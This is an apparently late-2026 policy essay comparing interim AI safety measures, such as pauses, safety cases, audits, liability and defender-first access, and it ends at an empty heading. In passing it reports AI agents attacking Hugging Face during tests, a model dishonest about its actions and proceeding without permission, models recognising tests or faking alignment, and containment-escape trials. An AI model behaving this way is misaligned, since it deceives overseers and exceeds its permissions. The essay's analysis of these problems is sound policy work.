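In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Casar was still campaigning for the bill on 30 November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills not passed into law by then lapse, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

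Only the pause in the bill is an interim measure, because the ban would continue even if somebody found a way to make superintelligence safe. The pause would end when Congress passed regulations, which is the wrong condition if the reason for pausing is a missing safeguard. If Congress passed weak regulations quickly, development would resume before the safeguard was finished. If Congress could not agree on regulations, development would stay paused even after researchers had finished the safeguard.

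### Stopping progress and approving its resumption

Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" to mean halting all further progress and "green-lighting" to mean approving further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting requires inspectors who can detect forbidden training, while green-lighting requires an institution that can examine a particular model, judge the evidence for its safety and permit the next step.

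He thinks green-lighting would be especially difficult between countries. To evaluate each other's models, they might have to share algorithms and other secrets. Governments would be reluctant to do this, and it could concentrate AI development in one place. Sharing would matter less if laboratories' security was so poor that rivals could steal the secrets anyway.

Governments could agree to stop development first and decide later how to resume. Carlsmith warns that this leaves them little time to decide if the halt is not fully effective everywhere. Someone outside the agreement would keep advancing, and the members would suddenly need to know which systems they could safely build in response.

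The proposals and pauses differ in what would end or ease them, and in who could bring that about.

| Measure | What ends or eases it | Who can bring this about |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's temporary pause | Rules under which training can resume | Government |
| Compute shares | No stated condition; shares change with measured capability | Government |
| Nine-month lag | Each model reaching the required age | Nobody needs to act |
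| Risk cap | Estimated risk below the cap | Company, if assessors agree |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | Nobody needs to act |
| Amodei's thresholds | Safety that matches capability | Company, if the agency agrees |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring first | Companies, under shared standards |
| OpenAI's September pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
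| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Development without catastrophic risk | Member governments |
| October 2025 statement | Scientific agreement and public support | No single person or body |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Comprehensive federal regulations | Congress |

A waiting period is easy to administer, but it ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses depend on progress, but the company that wants to resume also decides whether it has made enough. The risk cap and Amodei's thresholds avoid both problems, because a company can proceed by improving safety and somebody else decides whether it has. They would need the green-lighting institution that Carlsmith describes, which nobody has built yet.

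### Whether a halt would become permanent

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. California's ban on reactors is a precedent. The danger is greatest if supporters keep raising the standard of proof, as Carlsmith suspects some of his allies would. An agency that enforces a halt also employs people whose jobs depend on the halt continuing.

The AI Futures Project says domestic rules will stay useful for only a fairly limited time. Amodei describes a general international slowdown or pause as the most far-reaching step governments might agree on. He thinks it unlikely in the near future because countries would struggle to verify it and some might cheat, according to *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a report on his September essay by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

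These predictions concern different kinds of halt, so they conflict less than they seem to. If only the United States stops, its government will face more pressure each month to resume as China catches up. If every country with frontier AI stops and none can cheat, that pressure disappears, so the most effective halt is also the one most likely to last too long. Patients waiting for cures and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would still press to end the halt. They would have much more at stake than California's power companies did, but they would face an international agency instead of one state legislature.

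Some people would accept a permanent halt. Sanders and Casar want their ban on superintelligence to be permanent. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. A permanent halt is a mistake only if superintelligence could be made safe, or if the halt also blocks weaker systems that people could use safely. MIRI's compute limit would block some of these safe systems.

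Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the first reason but leave the other two. If Amodei would still refuse, as thezvi presumes, then Amodei's disagreement with MIRI is mainly about how hard alignment is, and a better agreement with China would not settle it.

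Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how the company would find out if he were wrong. A promise to stop needs a stated trigger, because otherwise the person who made it can always decide that the time to stop has not come. A halt needs an exit condition for the same reason.

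Legislators who fear a permanent halt could write an expiry date into the law and require a vote to renew it. If they deadlocked over renewal, development would resume whether or not the safeguard was ready, whereas without an expiry date the halt would stay in place. The choice should depend on whether resuming too early or halting too long would do more damage. Expiry is a sensible default for a rule that makes a company wait a few months before using a new model in research. A halt on a system that could kill everyone should continue by default, with a fixed date by which an agency must publish its evidence and decide whether to allow the next step.

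## Measures that require proof of safety first

A rule can also make the release of each new system depend on evidence about that system. The hospital agent, for example, could go on sale only once its developer had shown that the monitor catches sabotage. Any delay in the monitor would then delay the agent, so nobody would have to forecast when the monitor will be ready. A developer that wants to sell sooner would also have a reason to finish the monitor.

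A rule requiring proof of safety can apply before a company trains a model, before its own staff use it or before customers get it. The timing matters because a check before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during testing. Someone also has to decide who provides the evidence, who judges it and what happens if none is provided. In the weakest versions, the company that built the model makes all these decisions.

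### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a company's own promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the stated safeguard is ready. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

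Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50% for their promises to stop, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed might not count. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

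None of the companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Even a company that intends to keep its promise must therefore decide, under commercial pressure, what that promise requires.

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with an ideal, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

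Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague commitments as early versions that a company can try out and improve. He thinks a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so waiting for rigorous rules would mean having none when they are needed. He would judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they left open. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

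The largest reversal came in February 2026, after their scoring had ended. Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic postponed its next model that November, though by then it had no written commitment to do so.

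OpenAI's framework also has an exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause, because Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. This reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because a terrorist turned away by one company can go to the other. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a second model that might escape adds its own danger. If every company has such a clause, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

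In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In internal tests the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is the clearest case so far of a failed safety test stopping a release. But Altman said the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release it. A profitable model that customers wanted would be a harder test of the company's rules.

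### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case covers only its stated use, so one made for an agent in a hospital with technicians on duty does not cover the same agent working alone.

Safety cases for AI usually combine three kinds of argument, which Stelling and colleagues list:

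- Inability: the model lacks the skills to do serious harm.
- Control: the model may have those skills, but monitoring and containment would stop it.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

The developer of the hospital agent could hardly claim that the agent is unable to cause harm, because an agent that manages a network can also shut it down. The developer would have to show that the monitor works or that the agent is trustworthy, and preferably both.

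*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risks, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not make that decision alone, because everyone bears the risk.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Aviation and nuclear engineers, by contrast, can usually base their safety arguments on a design they understand.

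*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks on the people who write the case. Another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected training.

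These are good rules, and the one requiring a dissenting report is probably the best, because it gives somebody the job of finding what the training team missed. Thezvi thinks the plan would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried it out, though he doubts it would be enough. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee their decisions, but no outsider can.

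OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. During training, when alignment is least certain, the company relies more on control. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. After release, when customers give a model access to their own systems, the company relies more on alignment.

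An unready safeguard had already delayed work at OpenAI. In August it paused tasks that could run code or reach the internet until it had secured the systems they ran on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to frontier research. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covered. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to secure systems first, which is a sensible way to keep a restriction from slowing the research needed to lift it.

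### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Altman said OpenAI would follow and did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

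Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those removals without revealing what it removed.

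Other evaluators receive less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data is easy to defend, but withholding architecture is harder to defend because, as a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters, details that a company considers trade secrets can also bear on a model's risks. thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice.

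The arrangement is still a large improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three people had six days. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Unlike banking supervisors, who are backed by a government, an evaluator who finds a model unsafe can tell the public but cannot stop the company from using it.

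### Audits required by law

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

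The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explains every deviation. Within 30 days the company has to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The public mainly learns from the audit whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a weak one could pass. Thezvi adds that companies can game such documents. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy, and Stelling and colleagues found the second more comprehensive.

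An annual audit is also slow for companies that replace their models every few months. A bill in Massachusetts would have independent evaluators assess the models themselves for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency and reporting, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, and do not directly restrict development or release.

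### Powers to block a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. But companies don't need its approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a danger and act on it. A recall also achieves little once a developer has published the model's weights.

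No American agency has a comparable general power under federal law. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
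- The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. Anthropic's proposal is less strict, however. A manufacturer needs FAA certification before it can deliver a new type of airliner, whereas an AI company could release a model unless the agency overseeing AI objected. One suggested limit would also stop that agency from acting on its own risk assessment. It could punish a company that had skipped its evaluation but could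 do nothing about a model that had fooled a competent evaluator.

Anthropic proposes such limits because a government could misuse the power to block models. It also suggests requiring the agency to go to court, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its lead. That accusation fits this proposal poorly, because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small challengers. In November Amodei moved the first check earlier, and he now wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according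 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Regulators also need enough staff to use their legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and a company could release one anyway if the centre missed its deadline. Understaffing the centre could therefore defeat the rule. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, understaffing would stop releases, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the centre.

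The White House took a lighter approach with a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignores its auditor risks only its reputation. The accord may make a later law easier to pass, because the companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, or it may give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

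### Who has to prove what

| Measure | Who supplies the evidence | Who judges it | What happens if it is missing or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Company | Company | Company may stop |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Training team | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Training should not proceed |
| Embedded evaluators | Company, by giving access | Evaluators | Evaluators can publish |
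| Illinois act | Company | Auditor it hires | Publication, and penalties for violations |
| White House accord | Company | External auditor | Nothing enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Company and Commission | Commission | Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| Anthropic's framework | Company and evaluator | Agency, perhaps with a court | Agency can seek a ban on further releases |

Only OpenAI's safety cases stop work by default when proof of safety is missing, and OpenAI can change that rule at any time. The European Commission has the strongest legal power, but a model stays on the market until the Commission acts. An interim measure that combined the two would forbid the next step until a public body had accepted the company's evidence, which is roughly how Carlsmith's green-lighting would work.

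Requiring proof of safety first would also give the public body a great deal of power over the companies, and that body could approve a bad model. Its officials may reject too many models because they fear blame for an accident, or approve too many because they depend on the industry's expertise.

### When the tests are not ready either

All of these measures depend on someone being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The tests for this are immature, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Few people can confidently tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. Anthropic wants evaluators who can do this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

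Suppose 1,000 models come up for approval and 20% of them are unsafe. A test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Then 20 unsafe models and 760 safe ones pass, so 2.6% of approved models are unsafe. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only half of the unsafe ones, the share rises to 11.6%.

| Test | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
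|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Catches 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Catches 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| Two tests that each catch 50%, independently | 50 | 722 | 6.5% |
| Two tests that each catch the same 50% | 100 | 722 | 12.2% |

Even the weakened test is better than none, as long as nobody trusts it too much. If the hospital dismisses its technicians because the agent has passed, patients may be worse off than if nobody had tested it.

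The decline is also hard to see from outside. Of the 1,000 models, 220 fail the good test and only 140 fail the weakened one, so a regulator that counted refusals would conclude that models were getting safer. To find out how many unsafe models a test misses, testers have to try it on models they know to be unsafe, and those may be worse at concealing their faults than unsafe models that nobody has identified.

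Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). A model that recognises a test every time would produce consistent results, but they would not measure how it behaves elsewhere. She also wants developers to be held accountable for false negatives, where they rate a dangerous model as safe.

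How low the unsafe share of approved models has to be depends on the harm an unsafe model could cause. If the models are independent of each other, a 2.6% share makes it more likely than not that at least one is unsafe after 27 approvals. At 11.6%, it takes six. Either share is tolerable if the harm is a few hours of hospital downtime. If a single unsafe model could cause a catastrophe, even the test that achieves 2.6% is not enough on its own.

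A regulator could respond by refusing approval whenever the evidence is inconclusive. A bad test would then block the developer's own system, which gives the developer a reason to fund a better one. But models such as Astra often suspect that they are being tested, and a regulator that rejected every result from such a model might have to refuse every frontier model. The rule would then halt approvals until somebody built a better test. That may be the right outcome for a self-improving system, but for the hospital agent, the regulator could approve a narrower use, with technicians, for which it has enough evidence.

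Regulators can also require a wider safety margin. Suppose a stricter pass mark raises the share of unsafe models that the weakened test catches from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of safe models that fail from 5% to 30%. The share of approved models that are unsafe falls only from 11.6% to 9.7%, and the regulator rejects 200 more safe models to stop 40 more unsafe ones. A stricter mark catches models that only just passed, but a model that detects the test and behaves perfectly will pass at any mark. A margin is more useful in tests of capability, where a developer can put safeguards in place well before a model reaches the dangerous level.

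The most promising response is to require several kinds of evidence. In the table, a second test with different weaknesses almost halves the unsafe share, from 11.6% to 6.5%, but one that misses the same unsafe models stops none of them and rejects more safe ones. A regulator should therefore prefer evidence that does not depend on how the model internally represents its situation, such as records of real use with limited permissions, or readings of its internal computations once interpretability is good enough.

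Evidence for control has a similar advantage, because it does not require knowing the model's goals. A developer can instruct its strongest models to attack the containment and see whether they get out. For now, this evidence is probably easier to trust than any argument that a model's goals are benign. But developers have to repeat the test for every stronger model, because a new model can defeat defences that held against the last one, as AISI found with its simulated network.

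## Measures that limit harm while development continues

Companies may keep building stronger models while the tests for unsafe ones remain unreliable. Policy can meanwhile reduce harm by limiting who can misuse a system, what it can access and how much damage it does when it fails.

These limits protect people better against some dangers than others. In misuse, a person uses a system to cause harm. In an accident, the system causes damage that nobody intended, but people can still stop it. In a loss of control, people can no longer stop the system. The ratings below are rough judgements.

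| Measure | In the hospital example | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Only vetted hospitals may buy the agent | Good, until rivals catch up | Some | Very little |
| Resilience | The hospital keeps offline records and can run without the agent | Good, if ready in time | Good | Some against a weak system, little against a strong one |
| Liability | The developer pays for cancelled operations if it was careless | Some | Good, up to what the developer can pay | Very little |
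| Transparency | The developer publishes how it tests the agent | Indirect | Indirect | Early warning at best |

### Giving defenders access first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic admitted in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The restriction was meant to be temporary, as Anthropic planned to release the model publicly once it had such safeguards.

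In about a month the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a product to sell, but outsiders checked some of its other results. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

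Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. According to The Decoder, it released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, the same month. Anthropic decided for itself that it had met its exit condition, and the US government soon ordered it to suspend access to the model.

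Ordinary customers got a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking work, while a small group of testers got the full functions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Members of Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers in OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, were to get the full functions next. The other tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that refuse fewer risky tasks, such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

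This design depends on the barrier between the versions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a three-in-five chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers probably succeed less often, because separate filters also check requests and OpenAI applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

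Giving defenders access to AI models seems to have stopped some real attacks. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. The team confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

The developer also chooses who counts as a defender, so a small hospital that it doesn't invite gets no head start. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep admitting customers, and every new customer is another place from which access could leak.

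In August 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the best models by about eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model like Mythos widely by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Restricting access therefore helps only to the extent that defenders finish repairs before others catch up. It also offers no protection against a model that acts on its own inside the company that developed it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

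### Making society harder to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a dangerous capability will spread. It argues that controlling which systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses. It instead proposes reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by helping people avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a virus designed with AI, screening DNA orders could help people avoid an attack, respirators could protect them during one, and drugs could remedy some of the damage.

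The Institute for Progress recommends several measures of this kind:

- "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort, would give defenders AI tools and free compute to find and repair flaws in open-source software.
- "The Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of error. Its target is to secure the most important software before 2030.
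- Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and what they order.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in travellers, waste water and patients.
- The government would stockpile respirators and pay to keep drug factories ready.

The institute worries most about biology, because an attacker mainly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, whereas defenders need factories and equipment. It concedes that experts disagree about how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon, and that the effect measured by mid-2025 was not significant. It would still start building defences now, because they take time to build.

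The best argument for resilience is that it helps whether or not the missing safeguard arrives. A hospital with patched software and offline records is safer from criminals, faulty updates and its own AI agent. Even if alignment succeeds next year, the pathogen detectors will still find natural epidemics. In the break-even rule, such measures have a positive *e*, so a government can justify them without estimating *q*, the chance that the safeguard arrives in time. The institute adds that a more resilient country could tolerate more capable AI before needing to slow development.

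The usual reply is that defences take years to build while new models arrive within months. The institute's own numbers support this. It estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so they would double about seven times during a three-year Operation Patchlight.

Defenders also find flaws much faster than they can repair them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75 of them. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up.

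Rushed repairs can also cause harm. In November 2026, outages hit airlines, banks and Microsoft's services. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Some experts blamed emergency repairs that companies installed within hours, often without full testing. The evidence for this is incomplete. American officials found no sign that the outages were connected, although bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told members of Congress that rushed repairs had temporarily overwhelmed systems (ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), citing The Washington Sun). Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that officials have publicly tied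 only the NSA's own outage to AI, and that Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase gave other causes for theirs.

The time problem is a reason to start early and choose defences carefully. Security researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, but attackers are known to have used only 1,363 (about 1.4%). Repairing the flaws most likely to be attacked first therefore protects more people than treating every flaw as an emergency. Translating old code into a safer language takes longer, but it permanently removes a kind of flaw, whichever model is later used to search for it. Organizations can also keep offline records, which requires no new research.

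Resilience measures can fail for lack of staff, even when almost nobody opposes them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies that the Institute for Progress wants to lead this work, has lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, and his administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

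### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can work before a regulator knows which safeguard to demand. A developer that has to pay for the damage its system does has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and knows the system better than any official does.

Liability protects least against the largest losses because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could remove a danger by spending $200 million. If the danger is a 10% chance of hospital failures that would cost $5 billion, the company expects to pay $500 million in damages, so it buys the safeguard. If the danger is instead a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion, ten times the price of the safeguard. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million and it saves money by doing nothing.

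Insurance helps with medium-sized losses. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, and a law that requires insurance ensures that victims get some compensation even if the company goes bankrupt. However, insurers need failure rates to set prices, and outsiders have measured few for AI. Thousands of hospitals might also use the same AI agent, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas most house fires happen separately.

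No insurer could pay for a $2 trillion catastrophe. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what reactor companies could owe after an accident. That allowed the industry to grow, but it left the public to bear the risk of the worst accidents. If a government instead required full insurance for a catastrophe and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban on the technology.

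Courts also have to decide when a developer is at fault. In his November essay, Amodei says companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is hard to judge while no developer has a safety method known to work. If every company relies on the same weak monitor, a court might find that using it was reasonable.

A lawsuit in California is testing how far liability extends. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was one of more than 80 incidents caused by testing without adequate safeguards (ASPI, *Early Edition*, 2026). The suit concerns what models did during tests, so liability can apply before a company sells anything. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI released Astra in the meantime. The attack also did little damage, so compensation alone may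 be too small to change much.

According to the essay as thezvi quotes it, Amodei thinks liability needs to be combined with regulation, and he would keep companies liable even if they had obeyed every safety law. Keeping them liable makes sense while safeguards are immature, because legislators don't yet know which precautions will work and so cannot list them all. If obeying the list protected companies from lawsuits, they would have little reason to do more. thezvi agrees on both points and adds that liability alone does not align incentives well enough.

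The drawback for companies is that they cannot know in advance what a jury will consider careless. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, writes that he despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing "algorithmic design" choices. He had been more optimistic about the courts in 2025, when he based a proposal for federal legislation on existing liability law.

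### Disclosure in exchange for a freeze on state rules

Ball set out that proposal in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thought detailed government rules for reducing the gravest AI risks would probably cause more problems than they solved, because nobody knew when or how those risks would appear. His draft law would do three things:

- Companies that spend enough on AI research would have to disclose how they test for the gravest risks and reduce them.
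- Companies whose language models have enough users would have to publish how they intend those models to behave, including what they change for children.
- For three years, states could not pass AI laws of four kinds, covering algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

The first duty depends on a company's spending so that it also covers companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not plan to sell anything until it has built superintelligence. General laws on negligence, privacy and consumer protection would still apply to AI.

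Ball's proposal makes the disclosure duties permanent but ends the freeze after three years. States would then automatically regain the power to act, so they could respond if safeguards were still immature.

Supporters of a freeze on state laws argue that the laws conflict. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. A company covered by both has to meet the shorter deadline, as lockestep1776 notes in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. This is a fairly small burden, and supporters of state laws could count it as an advantage, because one strict state raises the standard everywhere. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter opposing the leading federal proposal to override state laws.

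Later proposals would have required states to give up more authority or given them less in return. The White House's March 2026 framework would have overridden state laws without imposing any transparency duties, as thezvi complains in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws. It set the threshold for blocking a model at imminent harm of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (an October issue of ASPI's *Early Edition*, citing Politico). A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

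Disclosure makes other measures work better, although it does not itself stop an attack or an accident. An insurer can use a developer's test results to set premiums, and a court can compare what a company did with what it said it would do. Fist and colleagues would legally require companies to disclose how they manage risks and what incidents they have had, but would let them decide what to publish about the science behind their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would also require reports on internal models that demonstrate, without prompting, an ability to substantially speed up AI research.

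Amodei had favoured transparency laws for years, but by June 2026 he thought they were no longer enough. He cited Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models already posed real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. Ball's proposal came before that model, so his case for waiting three years would be harder to make now.

### Why loss of control is harder to contain

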